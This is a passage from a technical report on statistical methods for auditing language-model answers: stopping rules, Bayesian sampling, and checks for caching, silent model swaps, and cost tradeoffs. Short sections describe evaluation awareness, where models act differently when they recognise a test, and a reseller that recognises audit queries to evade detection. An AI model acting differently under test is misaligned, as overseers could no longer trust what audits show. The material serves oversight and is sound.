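The judgements are also often wrong. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings of GPT-4o-mini's answers with a person's groupings. A small model trained for the task agreed with the person on 85% of pairs for questions with several distinct answers, and on 89% for questions where every answer meant the same thing. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, agreed on 84% and 80% respectively.

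Wrongly separating answers makes the model look less certain, and the coverage correction magnifies the error. If all ten answers have the same meaning but the judge puts one in a group of its own, the plain estimate rises from zero to 0.33. The corrected estimate rises to 0.53, because the correction treats the stray answer as evidence of other meanings that haven't appeared in the sample. Wrongly merging answers makes the model look more certain. A judge that treats "30 days" and "30 working days" as the same could hide a disagreement that matters to the company.

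Some of these errors are easy to avoid. Ciosek and colleagues found that the original code for semantic entropy occasionally put identical strings in different groups. Merging identical strings before calling the judge prevents this and reduces the number of calls.

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, treats the judge as unreliable. The method collects a judgement on every pair of answers, then looks for the groups that best fit all the judgements together, so a few wrong ones needn't change the result. Liu proved that, with a fixed number of groups of similar size, the error in the entropy due to grouping shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. The proof assumes the judge's mistakes are random, so more answers won't help if the judge always confuses "30 days" with "30 working days".

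How much grouping errors matter depends on how the overseer uses the groups. Noorani and colleagues tried four ways of grouping answers to trivia questions and found almost no difference in coverage or in how often their lists included "everything else". This is partly because they set the cut-off using labelled questions whose answers had been grouped in the same way, so the cut-off adjusts to the judge's usual mistakes. An overseer who picks an entropy limit without labels does not get this adjustment and would need to choose a new limit after changing the judge.

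## Weighing another sample against a wrong decision

The tests so far let an overseer limit how often mistakes happen, but they don't account for how serious the mistakes are. A 5% chance of false trust may be fine for a restaurant tip but reckless for a supply contract. If the overseer can put a value on each outcome, those values determine when to stop sampling.

Suppose that for each prompt, the company can trust the model, pay a person $5 to review the prompt, or buy another sample for 5 cents. It knows from past audits that 70% of its prompts are *settled*, meaning the model agrees with the reference answer 95% of the time. The rest are *unsettled*, and on those the model agrees only 60% of the time. Trusting the model costs the company an average of $100 on an unsettled prompt and nothing on a settled one.

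The $100 is a simplification, because the real cost depends on whether the answer is wrong, and estimating that from agreement requires labels.

### What another sample is worth

Let q be the probability that the prompt is unsettled, given the answers so far. Trusting the model has an expected cost of $100 × q, and a review costs $5, so the cheaper of the two has an expected cost of

min(100q, 5)

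After seeing whether the next answer matches, the company can update q and choose again. The sample's value is the expected cost of deciding now minus the expected cost of deciding after that answer. The sample is worth buying if its value is more than 5 cents.

A sample is worth nothing if the company would make the same choice whatever the answer. The next answer will move q up or down, but on average q stays the same, so the expected cost also stays the same unless one of the possible answers would change the decision.

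A match lowers q because matches are more likely on a settled prompt. It multiplies the odds that the prompt is unsettled by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, while a disagreement multiplies them by 0.40/0.05, or 8. The table shows a run in which every answer matches.

| Straight matches | Chance the prompt is unsettled | Expected cost of trusting | Value of one more sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | $30.00 | $0 |
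| 3 | 9.7% | $9.74 | $0 |
| 4 | 6.4% | $6.38 | $0.81 |
| 5 | 4.1% | $4.13 | $1.33 |
| 6 | 2.6% | $2.65 | $0.76 |
| 7 | 1.7% | $1.69 | $0.40 |
| 8 | 1.1% | $1.07 | $0.16 |
| 9 | 0.7% | $0.68 | $0.01 |
| 10 | 0.4% | $0.43 | $0 |

After five matches, trusting the model is cheaper than a review, so a company that had to decide then would trust it. But another sample is still worth buying. The next answer has a 6.4% chance of disagreeing, which would raise the probability that the prompt is unsettled to about 26%. The company would then pay $5 for a review instead of risking an expected loss of $25.62. The sample costs 5 cents and has a 6.4% chance of saving $20.62, which is $1.33 on average.

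After nine matches, a disagreement would raise the expected cost of trusting the model to only $5.20, barely more than the cost of a review. The next sample is worth about a cent, so a company that looks one sample ahead stops sampling and trusts the model.

### Looking further ahead

Looking one sample ahead works badly at the start. Before the first sample, trusting would cost $30 on average. One match would lower this to $21, which is far more than a review costs, so the first sample appears worthless. A company that applied the rule strictly would send every prompt for review and never discover that a few cheap samples could have prevented most of those reviews.

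The rule also stops too early because it assumes that the company must decide right after the next answer, when it could keep sampling after a disagreement. To allow for this, the company can use *dynamic programming*, which finds the best choice for each possible set of answers by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones.

| Policy | Expected cost per prompt |
|---|---|
| Trust at once | $30.00 |
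| Review at once | $5.00 |
| Trust after five straight matches, review at the first disagreement | $4.70 |
| Trust after nine straight matches, review at the first disagreement | $3.38 |
| Best policy, looking all the way ahead | $2.35 |

Under the best policy, the overseer trusts the model after 12 straight matches, or after 17 matches if there has been one disagreement, and sends the prompt for review if the first two answers both disagree. Most of this policy's advantage over the simpler one comes from allowing a single disagreement, because 37% of settled prompts produce at least one disagreement in nine samples, and under the simpler policy each of those prompts gets a review that costs $5.

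Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, uses a similar framework for a small language model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through its answer. The framework assigns a penalty to each step, to the handover and to a wrong final answer. A simple version compares only handing over now with finishing the answer, so it ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. Shaikh compares this option to a stock option, which has value even if the stock's price is as likely to rise as to fall, because the holder can decide later.

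In Shaikh's model, the larger model can be wrong too, and so can human reviewers. If a reviewer makes a $100 mistake on 2% of prompts, a $5 review costs an average of $7 once mistakes are included.

Giving up early can also save money and reduce errors. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) studied systems that try cheap models before expensive ones and can decline to answer. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so when a cheap model has difficulty, that can be a sign that an expensive one will too. Letting the cheaper models decline raised the share of unanswered questions by 4.1% on average, but cut costs by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%.

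### How the prices and the prior change the answer

The next table changes one number in the example at a time. Each entry is the number of straight matches needed. The one-step column assumes the company has already drawn enough samples for the rule to work.

| Change to the example | Trusting becomes cheaper than a review | One-step rule trusts the model | Best policy trusts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
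| None | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| False trust costs $1,000 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| A review costs $20 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| A sample costs 50 cents | 5 | 7 | Never: review at once |
| 10% of prompts are unsettled | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 50% of prompts are unsettled | 7 | 11 | 14 |

Five matches cut the odds that a prompt is unsettled about tenfold, so making false trust ten times as expensive adds only five matches, which cost 25 cents at 5 cents each. The price of a review hardly affects when the overseer should trust the model, because with samples this cheap, the best choice after one late disagreement is usually to keep sampling anyway. The price of a sample matters most at the beginning. At 50 cents each, sampling until a decision costs more on average than the $5 review it might avoid.

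The cost of a mistake is usually the hardest cost to estimate. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) compared models on difficult mathematics questions by assigning dollar costs to mistakes, delays and unanswered questions. Models that reason before answering were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. When a mistake cost 10 cents, a single large model often beat a sequence of models ordered from cheap to expensive. They conclude that for meaningful work, errors probably cost far more than running the model. If so, a company with only a rough idea of what it would lose by wrongly trusting a model's uncertainty should err on the side of more samples.

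### Adaptive-Consistency: stopping when the leader looks safe

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) proposed Adaptive-Consistency, a Bayesian stopping rule for majority voting, before most of the tests with error guarantees appeared. The rule became the standard baseline for later methods. It stops sampling at a fixed level of confidence and does not weigh the burden of another sample against how bad a wrong decision would be.

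The rule uses only the two most common answers so far. It initially assigns equal probability to every possible split between them. If the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the updated distribution for the leader's true share is a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. Sampling stops when the probability that this share is above one half exceeds 95%. Vote counts of 4–0, 6–1 and 8–2 all meet this threshold.

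Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 sets of reasoning and programming questions, usually with a cap of 40 samples. On average, the rule cut the number of samples by a factor of 3.3 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The largest cut was by a factor of 7.9. GPT-3.5-turbo used an average of 10.0 samples instead of 40, and its accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, used an average of 21.7, presumably because its answers varied more.

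These models are long out of date, but the rule doesn't depend on the model. Its main limitation for an overseer is that it uses the same 95% threshold for every question. At the prices in the company's example, trusting the model is justified only when the prompt is about 99.8% likely to be settled.

### Optimal Bayesian stopping with three groups

Adaptive-Consistency assumes that the overseer knows nothing about how the model's answers are usually distributed. An overseer who has asked the model many similar questions has some of this knowledge, and *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) shows how to use it to stop sampling earlier.

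Suppose the company knows that on questions like the one about ending the contract early, the model gives one answer 36% of the time and four others 16% of the time each. The company doesn't know which answer is the 36% one. After drawing some samples, it wants to know the probability that the most common answer so far is that one.

An exact calculation must cover every way of matching the observed answers to the known probabilities. There are 120 ways to match five answers and more than 3.6 million to match ten, so the calculation soon becomes too slow for live use. Huang and colleagues instead keep only three counts: the most common answer, the second most common, and all the others combined.

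This works because the most plausible way for the leader to be wrong is for the top two answers to have swapped places, so that the leader really has 16% and the runner-up 36%. The other answers are equally probable whether or not the top two have swapped, so they cancel out of the comparison. What remains is

odds that the top two are in the right order = (p₁/p₂)^(n₁ − n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities and n₁ and n₂ are the top two counts. In the company's case, each vote of lead multiplies the odds by 36/16, or 2.25, and a lead of five votes gives odds of about 58 to 1. Other rivals could also be the true favourite, but allowing for them changes the odds by at most a fixed factor, which matters less and less as the permitted error shrinks.

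The lead grows by p₁ − p₂ votes per sample on average, so for an error level δ the number of samples needed is roughly

ln(1/δ) / [(p₁ − p₂) × ln(p₁/p₂)]

For the company's question and a 5% error level, this comes to about 18 samples, compared with a minimum of about 76 for a test without prior knowledge. If the company kept only the leader's count and grouped the runner-up with the rest, it would need about 25. These approximations become accurate only at very small error levels, but they show how much a reliable prior could reduce the number of samples needed.

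Huang and colleagues simulated a model with eight possible answers, the most likely at 50% and the next at 20%. The table shows the average number of samples and, in brackets, how often the rule picked the model's most likely answer.

| Rule | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leader and remainder | 13.9 (96.7%) | 22.4 (99.5%) |
| Top two and remainder | 12.4 (96.4%) | 18.1 (99.2%) |
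| Exact calculation | 12.1 (96.2%) | 18.1 (99.2%) |
| Adaptive-Consistency | 24.6 (99.5%) | 44.1 (100%) |

Adaptive-Consistency draws about twice as many samples because it overshoots its target. But with a target of 70%, it stopped after a single sample and was right only half the time.

In practice, the overseer won't know the exact probabilities for a new question, only the range of distributions that earlier questions produced. Using three groups may then do worse than the exact calculation, but Huang and colleagues proved that it still beats the best rule without prior knowledge when the permitted error is small enough and the true distribution is among those the overseer considered. Tracking the runner-up becomes essential because the overseer can barely distinguish a clear favourite from a near tie using the leader's count alone. For example, the leader appears about half the time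 whether the top two answers have probabilities of 51% and 10% or 49% and 48%.

Huang and colleagues tested this version on recorded answers from three models, learning the possible distributions from 70% of the questions and testing on the rest. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, with a 99% target, it needed 6.2 samples for Qwen-2.5-72B, while Adaptive-Consistency needed 8.0. The figures were 5.1 and 7.6 for GPT-4o mini, and 9.1 and 12.0 for LLaMA-3.1-405B. But on DisambiguationQA, a harder set, it needed more samples than Adaptive-Consistency for GPT-4o mini, 14.2 compared with 12.6.

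With a 95% target, the new rule stopped after one sample on every CommonsenseQA question for Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini. These models are so consistent on this set that the first sample matches the model's most common answer more than 95% of the time, so the rule met its target without a second sample. This suits someone who wants answers with little compute, but it is useless to an overseer, who samples to find the few questions on which the model is inconsistent. A large enough penalty for false trust would prevent the rule from stopping so early.

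### Stopping when the estimate is precise: optstop

An auditor often wants an estimate of how well a model performs rather than a decision about each answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published a tool for this called optstop, which Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*.

After each batch of results, optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default) according to the statistical model. It stops when this interval is narrower than a limit set by the auditor. A limit of 0.05 means the estimate is good to within about 2.5 percentage points. The tool applies this rule both to repeated attempts at a single question and to whole groups of questions, such as one model's results on one benchmark. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped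 shrinking, optstop stops anyway.

Stopping early is most dangerous when successes are rare. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can ever carry out a cyberattack, and the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A short run of failures gives a narrow interval near zero, even though the model has the ability. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit.

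In a simplified calculation with a single success rate and a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, about 68 straight failures bring the width of a 97% interval below 0.05. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of failing that many times in a row. With the safeguard, the auditor needs about 348 straight failures, and the chance of missing the model's ability falls to 3%.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Pilditch ran every test to the end and compared the full results with those at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at that point differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

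The largest reductions were on tasks with continuous scores, where optstop stopped after 54 to 142 of 2,000 attempts and so never reached at least 58 of the 200 questions. That may not matter for an average score, but an auditor looking for rare failures would want to try every question. The main experiment didn't test the safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately.

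An auditor can also choose which prompt to repeat next. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep a separate Beta distribution for how likely the model is to show some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request, on each prompt. They use these distributions to choose the prompt for which another sample would be most informative. Suppose the model has refused one prompt ten times out of ten and another six times out of ten. If the auditor began by treating all refusal rates as equally likely, another sample would reduce the uncertainty about the refusal rate about three times as much for the second prompt as for the first.

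### Does it matter when the overseer stops?

Bayesian rules such as these check the evidence after every sample. With an ordinary significance test, checking this often makes an overseer more likely to trust the model wrongly. Many Bayesians say their methods don't have this problem. The psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues wrote in a well-known 1963 paper that researchers are free to collect data until they have proved their point or run out of "time, money, or patience".

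If the company stops after nine straight matches, those matches are just as probable whether it planned to draw nine samples or to stop when it felt confident. Given the answers, the decision to stop adds no information about the prompt, so the stopping rule cancels out of the calculation and q is the same either way. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that researchers can safely use this kind of evidence even when nobody has disclosed the stopping rule, whereas they have to account for the rule when calculating a conventional error rate. Pilditch makes the same argument for optstop.

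The argument is correct, but it doesn't settle how often an overseer will be wrong. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, distinguish three things people mean when they say that Bayesian methods can handle early stopping:

- The stopping rule doesn't change the posterior probability (q in the company's case). This is true as long as the prior doesn't depend on the stopping rule.
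- The posterior probabilities are right on average, so that prompts with a 1% chance of being unsettled turn out to be unsettled 1% of the time. This is true if the prompts really do vary as the prior describes.
- The chance of false trust stays below a fixed limit. This is true if the claim being tested specifies a single agreement rate, such as exactly 60%. If it covers a range of rates, the limit generally holds only on average over the prior.

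De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested the second claim by simulation. The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had shown that posterior odds stay accurate under early stopping when the simulated effects come from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald instead fixed the effect at one plausible value, with a fertiliser making wheat grow 30 centimetres taller on average. The posterior odds were only slightly off with a fixed sample size, but they overstated the evidence much more when sampling stopped as soon as they reached 10 to 1.

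The company could run into the same problem. Suppose it checks after every sample, trusts a prompt as soon as the calculated chance that the prompt is unsettled falls below 1%, and gives up after 40 samples. The next table shows what happens if the company's beliefs are right and if they are wrong in two different ways.

| What is true of the prompts | Unsettled prompts that it trusts | Trusted prompts that are unsettled |
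|---|---|---|
| 30% are unsettled, with 60% agreement (as assumed) | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 60% are unsettled, with 60% agreement | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 30% are unsettled, with 80% agreement | 40% | 15% |

If the company's beliefs are right, fewer than 1% of the prompts it trusts are unsettled, as promised. If it misjudges how common unsettled prompts are, the share rises to 2.5%. If it misjudges how consistent the model is on unsettled prompts, and agreement is actually 80%, the share rises to about 15%. Long runs of matches are common at that level of agreement, and the company reads each one as strong evidence that the prompt is settled.

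Checking after every sample makes this worse. If the company drew all 40 samples and checked only once, at the end, about 7% of trusted prompts would be unsettled, less than half as many as when it checks after every sample. That is still well above 1%, because the prior is wrong in both cases.

Adaptive-Consistency has the same weakness. If every split between two answers were equally likely, it would pick the wrong leader at most 5% of the time when it stopped with its target met. But if the model is evenly divided between two answers, the rule will still declare a leader within 40 samples about 40% of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well their rule works when the prior is biased.

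Better data about past prompts would help most. Shaikh proved that the extra loss from a policy like the company's depends on how far its estimated probabilities are from the true ones. Shaikh also proved that the upper bound on this loss shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

The company can also protect itself by assuming the worst about unsettled prompts. If 80% is the highest agreement rate at which trust would be a mistake, it can use 80% for all of them instead of its best guess of 60%. Each match is then weaker evidence, so the company needs 22 straight matches instead of nine to bring the calculated chance below 1%. At 5 cents a sample, the 13 extra samples cost 65 cents for a prompt on which every answer matches.

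## Checking that the samples are what the test assumes

A stopping rule can also mislead an overseer whose prior is right if the samples aren't what the rule assumes. Nearly every calculation so far assumes that the model's answers are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that users get their answers from the same distribution. The overseer has to check these assumptions, because ten matching answers look the same whether the model generated ten replies or a server returned one reply ten times.

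### Cached replies

Some services that pass requests on to a model can store its replies and return them when an identical request arrives. OpenRouter's *Response Caching* describes one such feature, and Cloudflare offers a similar one that keeps a reply for between 60 seconds and a month. Customers have to turn these features on, but a colleague may have done so to save money. If the company then takes the model's first answer as its reference, the next 59 answers will all match, even if the model is evenly split between ten different sums.

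An overseer can often spot cached replies from the text alone. If each token of a 200-token reply had a 90% chance of repeating, two separate runs would match in full less than once in a billion tries. Word-for-word repeats of long replies are therefore strong evidence of a cache, unless the temperature is close to zero. Repeats of short answers such as "30 days" don't give this evidence.

For short answers, the overseer can use billing and timing to detect cached replies. OpenRouter reports zero billable usage for a cached reply. It also says that cached replies arrive in 80 to 300 milliseconds, while a typical uncached request takes about 1.3 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.1 seconds for GPT-5.5. Suppose the overseer times three repeats of one prompt and three new prompts of similar length, in random order. Without a cache, every repeat would be faster than every new prompt only 1 time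 in 20, or 1 time in 70 with four of each. At 8 cents a response, the test costs 48 cents with three of each and 64 cents with four.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) uses a similar comparison, but it measures the time to the first token to detect a different kind of cache, called a *prompt cache*. This cache stores the work of reading the prompt, but the model still draws a new answer each time. Repeats are therefore faster without being dependent, so an overseer should time the whole reply. Adding a random reference number to each prompt avoids both problems with exact repeats, but it changes the prompt slightly.

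### Answers that share their reasoning

Some systems save computation by generating one piece of reasoning and sampling several answers from it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) point out in *Realized versus Population Reliability* that these answers are independent only conditional on the shared reasoning.

In the contract example, 80% of runs missed the amendment, and the answer then followed from the reasoning 99% of the time. Ten separate runs would all agree about 10% of the time, while ten answers branched from a single piece of reasoning would all agree about 90% of the time.

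The simplest precaution is to request each sample separately, in a new conversation. If the overseer wants to request several answers at once, it can check whether answers from the same request match more often than answers from different requests. In this example, two independent answers match 67% of the time and two branched ones 98% of the time. If the overseer makes eight requests for two answers each, all eight pairs would match about 4% of the time if the answers were independent, and 85% of the time if they shared their reasoning. The 16 answers cost $1.28. An overseer who doesn't know the 67% figure can shuffle the 16 answers into random pairs many times and count how often the shuffled pairs have at least as many matches as the real ones. The check is uninformative if all 16 answers are the same.

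### Silent updates and substitutions

Providers don't always tell customers when they change a model or the software around it. Many offer a version-pinned name, which suggests that the model behind it will stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that third parties hardly monitor whether it does. Even public changes can be easy to miss. When DeepSeek retired two versions of V4-Flash, it temporarily sent requests for them to V4.1-Flash, so old code kept working but got answers from a new model.

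*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a check for model changes that uses few tokens. On a few prompts, the two most likely first tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and hardware noise determine which one the model outputs at temperature 0. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, and the model then always outputs the same token. The overseer finds these prompts by running random short prompts three times each and keeping any that give different outputs. It then samples each of the kept prompts 50 times for reference.

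A later check takes three samples from each of five such prompts. When two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match 25% of the time by chance, so a match on one prompt is weak evidence of a problem. Matches on all five prompts would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

Chauvin and colleagues deliberately altered nine small open models, and in their tests a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time. Hourly checks at that level would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best other method that used only outputs reached 88%, for $67 a year. The team also checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes was also listed in the provider's change log. A 14-billion-parameter model had replaced a 7-billion-parameter one under the old name.

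An auditor can run this check before and after drawing samples to confirm that the model stayed the same in between. The check needs a temperature of 0 and a visible first token, so it won't work as designed on models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which don't accept a temperature setting.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works at temperature 1, for customers who buy access through a reseller and suspect they are getting a cheaper model. The overseer asks the model to choose at random from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, and compares how often it makes each choice with a stored reference from a trusted source. Each model has a distinctive pattern of choices, so five questions with 50 answers each are usually enough. For the four models in the cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5% of the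 time. With ten answers per question, this fell to about 98% for one of DeepSeek's models and 92% for GLM-5.3.

Each check costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time reference of 5,000 answers that costs between 6 and 96 cents. Comparing new answers with a reference collected from the same service last month should reveal an update in the same way. The test can also raise an alarm when only the model's settings have changed. That is useful to an overseer, because changed settings can change the answer distribution too, but the alarm doesn't show whether the model or its settings changed.

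A reseller might also send only some requests to the cheaper model. If it chooses those requests at random and treats the overseer like any other customer, the agreement tests remain valid, because the overseer's samples and the users' answers come from the same mixture of two models.

If a model changes during a test, the betting tests keep more of their guarantees than the other tests do. The simple bet against "at most half of answers match" stays valid as long as that claim is true at every draw. A certificate then shows that the match rate was above one half at some point during the test, but not that it still is.

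### When users get something different

Checking the model itself can miss changes in the product around it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep replies short. None of these affected the API, which developers use to send requests to the model directly. An overseer who sampled through the API would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code users were getting worse answers.

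Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic later removed the instruction about short replies as part of a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. Detecting a drop of that size, such as from 80% to 77%, takes about 4,000 samples of each version at 5% error levels, according to the formula for comparing two versions. Drawing the samples through the product that people use, with the same instructions and tools, takes much less work.

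Providers can also treat some requests differently on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it weakened the model's answers to requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. The model's documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), lists methods such as altering the prompt or the model's internal activity. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and decided after criticism to make the restriction visible. At that rate, an auditor would need about 10,000 randomly chosen prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Auditors who care about a particular subject therefore need to sample prompts on that subject.

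A dishonest provider could also recognise the test. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could spot their five questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed to avoid recognisable patterns in its queries, but the overseer must run a genuine copy of the model locally, which rules it out for closed models. The overseer can still hide test questions among ordinary requests, but has to pay for the extra requests.

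### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test prompts and ordinary prompts differently inside the network. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

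Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research showing that models that say they are being tested often behave more safely, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary from model to model. In one experiment it cites, adding such remarks to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most a small effect on their answers. The problem is probably worse for tests of dangerous behaviour than for questions about notice periods.

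An overseer can search the model's replies, and its reasoning if the provider shows it, for remarks about being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) does this by having a language model scan the transcripts and people review the ones it flags. This can miss cases, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. The study also measures whether models can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked, though a model that can tell them apart might still behave the same in both cases.

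Comparing the answers directly is more informative. The company could send the contract question 100 times as an exam question and 100 times as an email that an employee would write. This would cost $16 and would usually reveal a fall in agreement from 95% to 80%. If the two sets of answers match, the model may have treated both versions as tests. Copying real queries word for word reduces this risk. Repeating a query doesn't reveal the test to the model, because each request starts a new conversation and only the provider can see them all.

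### One prompt or the average prompt

Even if every sample is genuine, an overseer can draw the wrong conclusion by pooling answers to different prompts. Suppose the company certifies that the model has a majority answer about one contract. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that the usual certificates don't support the conclusion that the model usually has a majority answer about contracts, and that more samples of the same prompt won't help.

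They score each answer +1 if it matches a reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. For one prompt, the average score is positive if the reference has a majority. The company could ask about either of two averages:

- the average score for this prompt, which Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe call the *realized* claim;
- the average score over all the prompts the model might receive, which they call the *population* claim.

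Suppose the model always gives the reference answer on a third of prompts, and gives it 20% of the time on the rest. Overall, 47% of answers match, so the population claim is false. The company picks one prompt at random and bets that its answers will match, as in the earlier certificates. The first bet is slightly unfavourable. But after three matches in a row, the prompt is almost certainly one of the consistent ones, and the next answer will match with probability 99%. On consistent prompts the money grows without limit, so the company will certify nearly all of them. About a third of its tests will therefore end with a certificate, even though the error level is 5%.

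Each of those certificates is correct about its own prompt. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe proved that the 5% limit still holds for the realized claim, because the answers to a fixed prompt are independent. The population claim has no such limit. With a suitable mixture of stakes, the chance of a certificate eventually reaches at least the share of prompts on which the reference has a majority, whatever the error level. In a simulation where this share was 37% and the population claim was false, 32% of prompts received a certificate.

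The same argument applies to shared reasoning. If all the answers branch from one piece of reasoning, the certificate covers what the model answers after that reasoning, which could differ from its usual answer to the prompt.

### Effective sample size

The number of samples that repeated answers are worth depends on how much prompts differ. Let B be the variance of the average score between prompts, and W the typical variance of scores within a prompt. A single answer to a randomly chosen prompt has variance B + W. Two answers to the same prompt share the part that comes from the prompt, so their correlation is

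r = B / (B + W)

If the overseer averages n answers to one prompt, the differences within the prompt shrink but the difference between this prompt and others remains:

variance of the average = B + W/n = (B + W) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent answers, each to a different prompt, has variance (B + W)/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

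As n grows, this approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for interviews with several people from one neighbourhood.

Ten answers with a correlation of 0.48 have an effective sample size of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.48) = 10/5.32, or about 1.9. Thirty answers raise it only to 2.0, and no number of answers raises it above 2.1. These figures apply only to the population claim. For a claim about the prompt itself, ten separate requests still count as ten samples.

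### Measurements on Claude Haiku 4.5

The correlation of 0.48 comes from an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 for each of 300 school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 150 competition problems (AIME). For each problem, they used the most common of the first ten answers as the reference and scored the other 20 against it.

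| | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation r (95% interval) | 0.435 (0.208 to 0.619) | 0.480 (0.405 to 0.544) |
| Largest possible effective sample size | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Average score | +0.96 | −0.15 |
| Answers that match the reference | 98% | about 43% |
| Problems with a positive measured score | 99% | 33% |
| Problems certified one at a time | not given | 24% |

On GSM8K, a claim about one problem and a claim about the average would nearly always agree, because the model gave unanimous answers to 283 of the 300 problems.

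On AIME, the single-prompt test certified 36 of the 150 problems (24%), even though the estimated average score was negative. On 26 of these, more than 90% of the first ten answers had agreed. The test certified none of the 60 problems on which 30% or fewer had agreed.

The test issued no certificates for the 101 problems whose measured score was zero or negative, so there is no sign that it went wrong on individual problems, and the 24% is not evidence of an error rate five times higher than promised. However, none of the 36 certificates is evidence that the model has a majority answer to AIME problems in general.

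Some of the scatter on AIME may come from the set-up. The experiment limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics. If a reply had no clearly marked answer, the program took the last whole number in it, so unfinished solutions would produce nearly random answers. The experiment also covers only one model, and it measures correlation across prompts, not the correlation from shared reasoning.

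To test the population claim, the overseer can bet once per prompt instead of once per answer. For each prompt, it calculates the average score U and multiplies its money by 1 + λU, where λ is the stake. If the prompts are independent draws from the prompts the model will receive, each with its own reference, these bets don't make money on average when the population claim is false, and the usual 5% limit applies. In the simulation, this test wrongly certified 3.3% of the time when the average score was exactly zero. On the AIME data, it never issued a certificate, even when Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe repeated it on random resamples of the problems.

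### Dividing a budget between prompts and repeats

An overseer who wants to estimate the average over prompts must choose how many prompts to use and how often to repeat each. With N answers in total and n per prompt, the variance of the estimate is

(nB + W) / N

This rises with n, so if samples are the only expense, it is best to use as many prompts as possible, with one sample each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different estimate. Similarly, Chauvin and colleagues found that five prompts with ten samples each detected changes better than one prompt with 50.

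Repeats become worthwhile when each prompt has a cost of its own. If a prompt costs c and each sample costs s, the best number of samples per prompt is about

√[(c/s) × (1 − r)/r]

Suppose the company has $800 and must pay a clerk $5 per contract to remove confidential details. If each sample costs 8 cents and the correlation is 0.48, the formula gives √(62.5 × 1.08), or about 8 samples per contract. The table shows the standard error of the estimated match rate, using the rate measured on AIME and assuming that every prompt already has a reference answer.

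| Samples per prompt | Prompts cost nothing | Prompts cost $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points (10,000 prompts) | 3.9 points (157 prompts) |
| 8 | 1.0 points (1,250 prompts) | 3.1 points (141 prompts) |
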